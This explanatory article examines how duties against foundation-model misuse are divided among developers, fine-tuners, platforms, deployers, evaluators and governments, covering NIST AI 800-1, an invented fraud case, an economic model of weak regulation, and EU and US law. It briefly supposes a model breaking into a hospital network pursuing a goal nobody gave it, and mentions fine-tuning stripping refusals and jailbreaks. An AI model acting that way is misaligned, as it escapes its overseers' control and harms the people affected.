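# Who Does What About Foundation-Model Misuse: Fine-Tuners, Deployers, Evaluators, Auditors, Civil Society and Government

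## The actors between a foundation model and its misuse

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The company that trains it, the initial developer, rarely supplies it directly to everyone who uses it. Other firms rent out the computers it runs on, host copies for download, retrain it on their own data, build applications around it and sell those applications through app stores. Someone who wants to hurt people with the model can reach it at any of these points, and no single company sees everything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has tried to set out what each party should do in a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1.

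### Misuse risk and marginal risk

Misuse risk is the probability and severity of harm from someone deliberately using a model to cause it. This definition follows the second draft of the guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was an office of NIST, wrote both drafts. The harms used as examples from here on are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and sexual images of children or of real adults who have not consented. The institute counted the images as a current harm and help with a biological or chemical weapon as a potential future one.

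The word "deliberately" excludes accidents and cases where a model acts on its own. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records. If an extortionist had a model write the malware, that is misuse. If the hospital's own software agent deleted the files by mistake, it is an accident. If a model broke into the hospital's network in pursuit of a goal nobody had given it, that is what researchers call misalignment. Closing an account may stop the extortionist but does nothing about the faulty agent, so the parties who can help differ from case to case. The institute left accidents out of the guideline. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepted the limit to misuse in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, but called misalignment an equally important risk and asked NIST for guidance on that too.

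Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. To estimate it, a developer has to ask what an attacker could do without the model and which steps toward the harm the model makes easier. Most serious harms take several steps, and a model may help with only a few. Someone with perfect instructions for a nerve agent still needs the precursor chemicals, and controls on those chemicals may matter more than anything the model's developer does.

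A model can also add risk by attracting more attackers, even if it makes none of them more skilled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people a year try to write ransomware with existing tools and one in a hundred succeeds. If a model draws in four hundred more people at the same success rate, the expected number of successes rises from one to five, and the marginal risk is the harm from the extra four. The institute accordingly told developers to consider scale, frequency and cost, along with the number of malicious actors.

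Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) commented on the first draft, asking for release decisions to focus on marginal risk, and the second draft put more weight on the idea. But because the institute included existing models in the baseline, each release of a capable model can lower the marginal risk of the next one. Ten developers could each add little risk by this measure while the total risk rises substantially.

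### One model, from training to user

A developer might build a model that handles text, code and images, and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. It might also publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, for anyone to download.

The initial developer knows the model best at the start. Before release, it can filter biological sequence data or known abuse images out of the training set, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and measure what the model can do. It can also watch for misuse on its API and cut off customers. It cannot monitor downloaded copies, cut off the people using them, or recall them.

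The cloud company that supplies the servers helps protect the model's weights from theft. The institute called theft unauthorized access and distinguished it from unauthorized use, in which someone with a legitimate account breaks the rules or jailbreaks the model (gets it to ignore its safeguards). Locks and network defences help only against theft.

A hosting platform stores the published weights and the variants that other people upload. It can read uploaders' descriptions and remove variants advertised as free of refusals. Once a user downloads the files and runs them on a private machine, the platform cannot see how they are used.

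The next actor is the fine-tuner, who changes the model's parameters by training it further. The fine-tuner chooses the new data and can test the result, but usually knows little about the original training data. Further training can also remove the refusals that the initial developer put in.

A small firm then builds a photo-editing application on the fine-tuned model and offers it to the public, which makes the firm both an application developer and a deployer. The firm decides whether the application accepts photographs of real people, which filters check requests and results, and who may open an account. It can see users' requests, which the fine-tuner and the hosting platform cannot, but it depends on them and on the initial developer to learn of weaknesses in the underlying model. The app store that lists the application sees its description and the complaints about it, and can remove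 it.

Only the user knows what the output is for. A defender and an attacker can ask for an explanation of a software vulnerability in the same words. If the user posts a fake nude of a classmate, the social network hosting it can plainly see the harm but may not know which model produced the image.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan et al., 2026), a survey from the governance research centre GovAI, sorts current safeguards into levels that fit this chain quite well. Filtering the training data and adjusting the model after its main training both change the model itself, so every copy keeps the effects of the initial developer's choices until someone undoes them. Monitoring and access control are applied around the model by whoever runs it. Publishing the weights therefore leaves these two safeguards to anyone who runs a copy. The survey's remaining safeguard, evaluation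 before deployment, informs the decision whether to publish the weights at all.

### NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and published it in July 2024. The draft said that downstream developers and deployers, third-party evaluators and auditors, civil society organisations and government agencies have important roles, but that "they are not the focus of this document". The reason it gave was that initial developers do most to determine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how others get access to it.

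More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. NIST published the second draft on 15 January 2025. Its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists new material for other actors in the supply chain among the main changes. Developers remained the main audience, a choice that commentators dispute.

Both drafts use "foundation model" more narrowly than most people do. The term covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. An image generator with two billion parameters is too small to count, even if it is well suited to making abusive images. The institute acknowledged that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models, but left those to other guidance.

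The core of the second draft is a set of seven objectives:

1. *Identify potential misuse risk.* Before training, forecast the model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and write threat profiles: who might misuse the model, for which tasks, and with what harm.
2. *Plan to manage misuse risk.* Match each worrying capability to a safeguard, and set aside the time and money for it.
3. *Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary).* Guard the weights against outside thieves and insiders.
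4. *Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments.* Test what the model can do, and have red teams (testers who play the attacker) try to get past its safeguards.
5. *Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.* Put safeguards in place, assess the risk that remains, and change or delay the release if it is too high.
6. *Monitor and respond to misuse.* Watch for misuse, prepare for incidents, open reporting channels, and offer safe harbours, promises not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith.
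7. *Disclose misuse risk management practices.* Publish regular transparency reports and share verified incidents.

The second draft is looser than the first on risk thresholds. In 2024 the institute asked each developer to decide in advance what level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable, with a threshold for every threat profile. In 2025 it asked developers to match safeguards to capabilities and to consider the risk in light of their own "organizational risk tolerances". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among five changes the group wanted.

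In Section 3 of the second draft, the institute set out a role for each of eight other groups and referred most of them to particular objectives.

| Group | Step the institute suggested | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute providers | Protect weights with physical and network security, in proportion to the risk | 3 |
| Model hosting platforms | Adopt terms of service that reduce misuse; monitor for misuse and report it | 6, 7 |
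| Downstream model adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the initial developer's information and manage the risks of their own deployment | All if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |
| Distribution platforms | Set terms of service; add safeguards to models that people can use directly; monitor and report | 6, 7 |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Supply outside knowledge of the risks; help to set standards for evaluations and audits | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
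| Academics and external researchers | Develop safeguards, ways to measure misuse risk and better ways to manage it | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings; enforce the law; support outside evaluators and auditors; strengthen society's defences | None |
| Users and the public | Report misuse, and report model flaws (weaknesses in a model or its safeguards that could lead to misuse) | None |

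The institute used mild wording, writing that these actors "should" put appropriate processes in place but describing almost entirely what each group "can" do in the eight entries. Readers also have to adapt the cross-referenced objectives to their own roles, because the institute wrote them for an organisation managing its own foundation model. Under Objective 6, for instance, it advised developers to ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse. A hosting platform that follows the reference will find that it is the one being asked to monitor, with little guidance on how to do so.

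Civil society, which the institute had named in 2024, has no entry of its own among the eight. It appears under Objective 6, where the institute told developers to encourage findings from civil society organisations, the public and outside researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, still called the second draft "a marked improvement" (CDT, 2025).

### Evaluation and audit

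The fifth group in the table combines two jobs. Suppose a developer has published a rule for itself that before every release, a red team must attack the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and the developer must delay the release if the team gets through.

An evaluator tests the filter. It recruits chemists and people who are good at jailbreaking, gives them a fixed number of hours and a harmless stand-in for the real task, and reports how often they succeeded.

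An auditor checks the company. It asks for the kind of records the institute listed under Objective 4: the red team's goal, expertise, time, resources and access, and a summary of the results. It compares the test date with the release date, and finds out whether the executives who approved the release had read the results.

An evaluation and an audit can have opposite results. If the filter withstood every attack but the company ran the test a week after launch, too late under its own rule, the evaluation is reassuring and the company fails the audit. A company whose rule requires only one afternoon of testing can pass the audit without anyone learning much about the filter.

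### The status of the guideline

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary. The institute let organisations meet the objectives as they judged appropriate to the risk, and allowed for alternative practices. The document is also still a draft. Comments on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, the last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a policy tracker. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the grounds the institute cited for its work, on 20 January, five days after that version appeared, but the institute had also cited a statute and a national security memorandum. In June, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more toward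 the potential of commercial AI, while keeping its work on testing and vulnerabilities. On 29 September 2026 the president ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by November NIST was calling the centre CAISSI.

NIST does not appear to have finalised, replaced or withdrawn the guideline, AI 800-1. As of early December 2026, NIST's news list for the centre showed nothing about it after the second draft. The list might omit a quiet withdrawal, but it would almost certainly include a final version.

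The centre has meanwhile turned to measurement. It published NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and then a document on the statistics of evaluations. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much a model helps its users. The division of labour is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants about incidents that included misuse and malfunction, listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters the agency had yet to clarify.

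## How to decide who should carry which duty

Until somebody assigns a duty, each party can assume that another is doing the work. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with them. Brown suggests principles that regulators can use to assign duties, and NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government summary of public comments, gives reasons for placing them at either end of the chain. Together they give four tests: who controls the relevant step, who has the information, who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and who can be held legally accountable.

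### The four tests in a case of fraud

In an invented case, a large company publishes the weights of a language model. Two people who run a small software firm fine-tune it on transcripts of successful sales calls to make it write warm, persuasive messages, then upload the result to a hosting platform. They never check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and it no longer refuses most of them. A gang downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. The gang uses it to write to pensioners in the name of their banks, and one pensioner sends them $20,000.

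Control passes from one party to the next. Only the large company could have kept the weights private. The two fine-tuners chose the transcripts and could have trained the refusals back in, and the platform could have declined to list the model. The control test is most useful for ruling duties out. For instance, requiring the large company to monitor the gang's messages would achieve nothing.

Information is just as scattered. The large company knows what went into the original model but may never hear of this version. The fine-tuners know what they added but not that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The bank and the pensioner learn of the fraud first but cannot tell which model wrote the message. Brown proposes sharing information in both directions along the chain. If the original developer documents how it trained and tested the model, a firm that retrains it can reasonably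 take on more of the responsibility. A firm that finds a fault needs a way to report it back up the chain.

Who can prevent the harm most cheaply depends on how many models are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a model's refusals costs $1,000. For this one model, the fine-tuners can clearly do it most cheaply. But if 5,000 other firms fine-tune the same model, the tests cost about $5 million in all, and it would be cheaper for the large company to spend $2 million on refusals that survive fine-tuning, if it knew how to make them. The bank might do better than any of them, because a one-day hold on a pensioner's first large payment to a new account also works against fraudsters who write their own letters.

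Accountability depends on whom a court or regulator can reach, and on whether that party can pay. The gang is anonymous. The fine-tuners could not compensate many victims and may have uploaded the model under a false name. That leaves the platform and the large company. The company is rich and easy to find, but it did less than the fine-tuners to make this fraud possible, and it may be abroad. A British or American regulator would struggle to impose duties on Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Brown expects this problem in the UK, where the deployer will often be a local firm and the developer a foreign one.

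The 1916 case *MacPherson v. Buick* shows how awkward the conflict can be. The New York Court of Appeals held that Buick had to test the components of its cars because, according to Brown, neither the buyer nor the dealer had meaningful insight into how they were made. Buick had bought the faulty wheel from another manufacturer. The two fine-tuners resemble Buick because they put the finished product on the market, but they also resemble the dealer because they cannot see inside its main component.

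The conflict is easier to handle if several parties share responsibility. Before publishing the weights, the large company can measure how easily fine-tuning removes the refusals, and tell people the result. The fine-tuners can repeat the refusal test on their own version, and the platform can act on complaints. NTIA likewise concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable and should pass information to each other. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) also advises policymakers to draw on constraints across the wider ecosystem.

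The right division of duties depends on the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI laws by harm, by the design of the intervention and by the actor it targets. If the gang had wanted a nerve agent, the large company could have removed the most dangerous chemistry from the training data with little loss to most users. It cannot do the same with persuasion, because honest salespeople need it too, so early control is much more useful against the nerve agent than against the fraud.

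### The dispute over NIST's draft

The dispute over NIST AI 800-1 is also mainly about how much weight to give early control. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute said it focused on initial developers partly because they have insight into a model's design, development and baseline capabilities. They can also act early, when one safeguard can reduce risk across many later applications.

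Industry groups had objected to this focus in 2024. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, asked NIST to cover either the whole chain or only the risks that developers are uniquely placed to mitigate. It argued that the same technical task, such as summarising text, can carry very different risks depending on whether the text is a lunch menu or threats from a terrorist organisation, and that the developer cannot foresee every such use. The Alliance also objected to practices that make little sense for open models, such as withdrawing access or monitoring use after release.

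SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, similarly argued that two of the seven objectives, measuring misuse risk and gathering information about misuse after deployment, depend on who is using the model and how. It also warned that voluntary guidance may become mandatory, because lawmakers had started to write NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado. A developer might later be legally required to follow a recommendation that it cannot follow today.

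Others would place more of the duties on one side. The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the operators who deploy algorithms, because operators make the most important decisions about how the algorithms affect society. But a group of European civil society organisations argued in a 2022 letter about the EU AI Act, which Brown describes, that moving the obligations entirely downstream would make AI systems less safe. They said downstream companies lack the capacity, skills and access to change the underlying model, but still wanted those companies to handle human oversight and testing for the particular use.

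CDT took a middle position on NIST's second draft. It welcomed the advice for actors other than developers and wanted hosting platforms to promote good documentation of misuse risk, but it did not ask NIST to give up its focus on developers. The Center for AI Policy also welcomed the wider guidance. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

The industry groups are right about monitoring after release, at least for open models, but their case is weaker for work that has to happen before release. If the large company in the fraud case does not measure how easily its model's refusals can be removed, a two-person firm is unlikely to do it instead. The Alliance also speaks partly for companies that develop open models, and those companies would benefit from lighter duties on initial developers.

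### Three ways to regulate modified models

NIST could only give advice. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) asked what governments should require, with the EU and the UK in mind. They assumed that governments would regulate initial developers regardless, and looked at people who modify someone else's model by fine-tuning it or building software around it. They did not cover firms that use a model without modifying it.

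Modifiers can make a model more capable as well as weaken its safeguards. In a study that Williams and colleagues cite, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

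A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, test the modified model, update its documentation, replace any safeguards they had weakened and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the initial developer, and well-meaning firms would know what to do. But the number of modifiers would make this hard to enforce. Hugging Face, a hosting platform, reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would cost start-ups proportionately more than large companies, so some might leave the market and others might ignore the rules, hoping nobody noticed. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to find the risks they have created.

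A government could instead make the initial developer limit what happens downstream. The developer might have to test which modifications are dangerous, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, or cap further training at, say, 10% of the original compute. Several large developers already do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. But the regulator could not act directly against a firm that made a dangerous modification. A developer might also evade a narrow rule by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning, or be overly cautious, banning useful modifications and storing customers' conversations for long periods. Most of these measures are impractical for open models, including the model in the fraud case.

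The last possibility is to pass no new rules about modification and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. A court can deal with a danger that no lawmaker foresaw, and careful firms avoid the cost of compliance. But the pensioner would have to show, with little access to the evidence, that someone in the chain failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Courts also develop this law slowly. Guidance is quick to issue, and a court might consult it when deciding what reasonable care means, but small firms have little reason to follow it.

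Williams and colleagues recommend a combination. Governments should issue guidance for both groups now, and any law for initial developers should make them account for likely modifications when they assess risk. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some modifiers directly if enough of it appears. The sketch of such a rule has three questions:

1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no new duties.
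2. Did the modifier knowingly change the safeguards in a significant way? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to think that the risk may now be unacceptable? Examples are a warning from the initial developer, a large gain in capability at dangerous tasks, or a very large amount of compute.

A modifier covered by the second or third question would have to register and show either that the modification had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with that risk.

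The duty would probably not apply to the two people in the fraud case, because they did not know they had damaged the refusals, they used little compute, and nobody had warned them. It would apply to a firm that advertised the same model as free of refusals, provided that the law covered the original model. This line seems reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes without burdening thousands of small firms, but it leaves ordinary fraud to guidance, the courts and the banks.

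### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule for one firm also changes what other firms do. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that "which single actor is best placed to prevent harm?" is therefore the wrong question. He compares AI regulation to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the ingredients.

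Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turned this idea into an economic model with a regulator and two firms. The generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular market. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
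3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level of its choice.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, and the firms divide it.

Both firms want profit, and either can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version the product has only one attribute, safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. Let *g* be the level the generalist reaches and *s* the final level. If the firms split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, then:

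- generalist's profit = *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist's profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the next increment would cost more than the specialist's half of the extra revenue. It therefore adds 0.25, however much the generalist added. The generalist faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The firms already reach 0.50 together, but under this rule the generalist can stop investing altogether. The specialist then has to supply the whole 0.49, which costs it 0.2401. Its revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. The generalist loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

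A lower floor can do more damage. The table applies the equations of Laufer and colleagues to several rules, always with an equal split.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
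| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.38 cuts safety by about a quarter. At 0.37, the generalist would earn less by doing nothing than by investing as before, so it keeps investing and safety stays at 0.50. The harmful floors in this example lie between 0.375 and 0.50. A regulator could easily set one by accident, such as by writing into law a standard slightly below current practice.

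In their own proof, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain for the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit. With a floor of 0.49, the generalist gets about 88% of the revenue, each firm adds 0.245, and safety again falls to 0.49. They also proved that, with costs of this shape, every fixed split that gives both firms a share has some floor that is harmful. When they added performance as a second attribute and solved 49,686 games by computer, some floors again backfired, mostly those set just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

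The last row of the table shows their more hopeful result. With a floor for each firm, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone would not have achieved this. If the generalist invested 0.50 on trust, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. The law lets each firm rely on the other. But a strict rule on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1.00 in this example. Adding a floor for the generalist changes who pays for that safety and leaves the specialist with a profit.

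### What the result depends on

A safety floor can backfire only if it is set below the level the firms would reach without it. If the floor is at or above that level and the specialist complies, final safety cannot fall. Backfiring also requires the generalist to expect compliance, because it cannot safely cut back if the specialist might ignore the rule.

The specialist must be able to replace the work that the generalist stops doing. In the model it always can if it spends enough, because safety is a single number and it does not matter who supplied it. Real safeguards are less interchangeable. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer describes a company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes and cannot easily find the weaknesses it has inherited. If such a company could not make up for the missing work however much it spent, the generalist would have to keep investing or lose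 the sale.

The generalist must also have had a reason to invest in safety. In the simple version, it invests because customers pay for safety. This fits medical software better than misuse, where the victims, like the pensioner, have often bought nothing from either firm. Unless lawsuits, reputation or regulation give the developer a reason to prevent fraud, there may be little voluntary effort that a weak rule could reduce.

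The proof also does not cover a generalist that receives no share of the specialist's revenue, which is the usual position of a company that gives its weights away. In the model, such a company invests nothing in safety even without a rule. The result applies most directly to a developer that sells access to its model and earns more when its customers' applications do well. Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law, so it cannot show how often real companies cut back in this way. Still, the result gives regulators a reason to check what the developer will do before they set a modest standard for application companies alone.

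## How the law classifies fine-tuners and deployers, and who is liable

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both the companies that train models and the companies that build products on them. Each company has to work out which role it holds, and that role can change when it fine-tunes a model, puts its own brand on a product or finds a new use for it. California, New York and Illinois have laws that cover only the largest developers. Victims seeking compensation usually have to rely on older law.

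### Finding a company's role in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window. Its nearest term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". A model provider develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. A system provider does the same with a system. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The photo-editing firm described earlier is a system provider. An estate agent who retouches pictures of houses with the firm's app is a deployer, but someone who uses the app for fun at home is not.

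A company can find its role in five steps, based on the Act and on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

1. *Check whether the model is general-purpose.* The usual test is whether training took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps) and whether the model can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute went into it.
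2. *Find out who first supplied the model in the EU.* That company is the model provider, even if it is based elsewhere and charges nothing. If it uploads the model to a hosting platform, it remains the provider and the platform does not become one. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the role.
3. *Compare any modification with the original training.* A company that uses more than a third of the original compute to modify the model normally becomes the provider of the modified version.
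4. *Ask whether the company supplies a system built on the model.* If it does so under its own name, it is a system provider.
5. *Look for high-risk uses.* A company that only uses someone else's system is a deployer. It becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose such as hiring.

One company can hold several roles at once. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can still hold these roles when it keeps a model in-house.

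Companies can also change legal roles without noticing. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to screen a few job applicants. In their reading, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result. The consequences are limited for now, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

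In the fraud case from the previous section, the large company is the model provider. The two fine-tuners may have no role under the Act, because they published a model without building a system around it and probably changed it too little to become its provider. The classification matters because model providers have the strongest duties on misuse. Gardhouse and colleagues found relatively little in the Act itself about people misusing AI agents, but found extensive measures against misuse in the voluntary code of practice for model providers.

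### The one-third rule

Lawmakers did not specify in the EU AI Act how much someone must change a model to become its provider. The European Commission decided that only a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk should count. Its indicator is whether modifying the model takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the large company's model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, an approximation that the guidelines also give:

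- original training = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

If the fine-tuners train once on 100 million tokens of sales transcripts, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. They would need 5 trillion tokens of transcripts to reach it.

A fine-tuner who doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model has to use a fixed threshold instead. For most models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The two fine-tuners would be far below either threshold.

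Yet 100 million tokens can be enough to change which requests a model refuses. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. So although compute is a reasonable sign that someone has built what amounts to a new model, with new knowledge and skills, it doesn't reliably show whether the old safeguards still work.

The European Commission set the threshold for a narrower purpose, reasoning that a modification this large would use a lot of new data and could change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not foresee. It made the threshold relative because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute. It conceded that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and called the rule primarily forward-looking. It does not appear to have revised the rule by early December 2026, although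 it gained the power to enforce model providers' duties in August.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. It must document what it changed, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A fine-tuner just below the threshold has none of these duties.

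Under the draft guidelines, as Hacker and Holweg describe, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to the original compute, took the model past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have made the second company a provider under the draft, but the company does not meet the published test because it used less than a third of the original compute. Companies could in theory divide a large training project this way.

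The alternative is to look at behaviour directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest comparing the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. Regulators could use compute or the amount of data as an easier substitute once experiments had shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour. The researchers set no threshold, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to put a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A compute threshold would need such a limit to serve as a safety test.

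Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong. Exceeding the threshold or failing the scan could each make a company a provider. A company that fine-tunes on well-chosen industrial data would normally do neither, while one that fine-tunes on hate speech would fail the scan. They rejected the stricter option of presuming that every fine-tuned model is substantially modified until full testing shows otherwise, because many small companies could not carry out the tests.

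Their scan would improve on compute alone, but it might well miss the fraud case, because sales transcripts look harmless and the fine-tuners would have found the damaged refusals only by testing the model. The scan would be more useful against a firm that sets out to remove refusals. The Commission might already be able to reach such a firm, since the one-third threshold is only an indication and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

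The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban does not depend on how much compute was used to train the model, so a "nudification" app can fall under it even if its model had very little training.

### Three American laws for the largest developers

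California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a much higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. All three put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also requires outside audits.

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting its training into stages. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, so a small firm does not become one by fine-tuning a large developer's model. New York amended its act to follow California's more closely, and Illinois appears to count compute similarly.

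The table sets the fine-tuning run from the fraud case, 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, against each line that could apply to it.

| Test | Line in operations | How many times larger than the fine-tuning run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 800 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | About 2.4 million |

The large company in the fraud case would also fall outside the state laws, however rich it is, because training its model took only about a sixteenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Hosting platforms, app stores, application developers and deployers are also outside all three laws unless they train frontier models themselves. Most specialised image generators are outside them too. A start-up that exceeds the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties in California,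 such as publishing a transparency report for a new frontier model.

Which laws apply also depends on the kind of harm. California's law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A fake nude or a pensioner's lost savings falls far below these thresholds. Other laws, such as those on fraud and intimate images, may still apply, regardless of who trained the model.

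### Negligence and the criminal in between

A company with no duties under any of these laws can still have to pay for harm. The European Commission says its guidelines do not apply to EU law on liability, and California's SB 53 leaves penalties to the state's attorney general. The pensioner would probably have to sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

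Every company in the chain can argue in its defence that the gang caused the harm. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a careless party liable if someone else then deliberately committed a crime, because they may treat the crime as an intervening act that breaks the causal link between the carelessness and the harm. American courts make an exception when the crime was foreseeable, especially when the danger of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a customer's keys to a stranger would struggle to put all the blame for a resulting burglary on the burglar.

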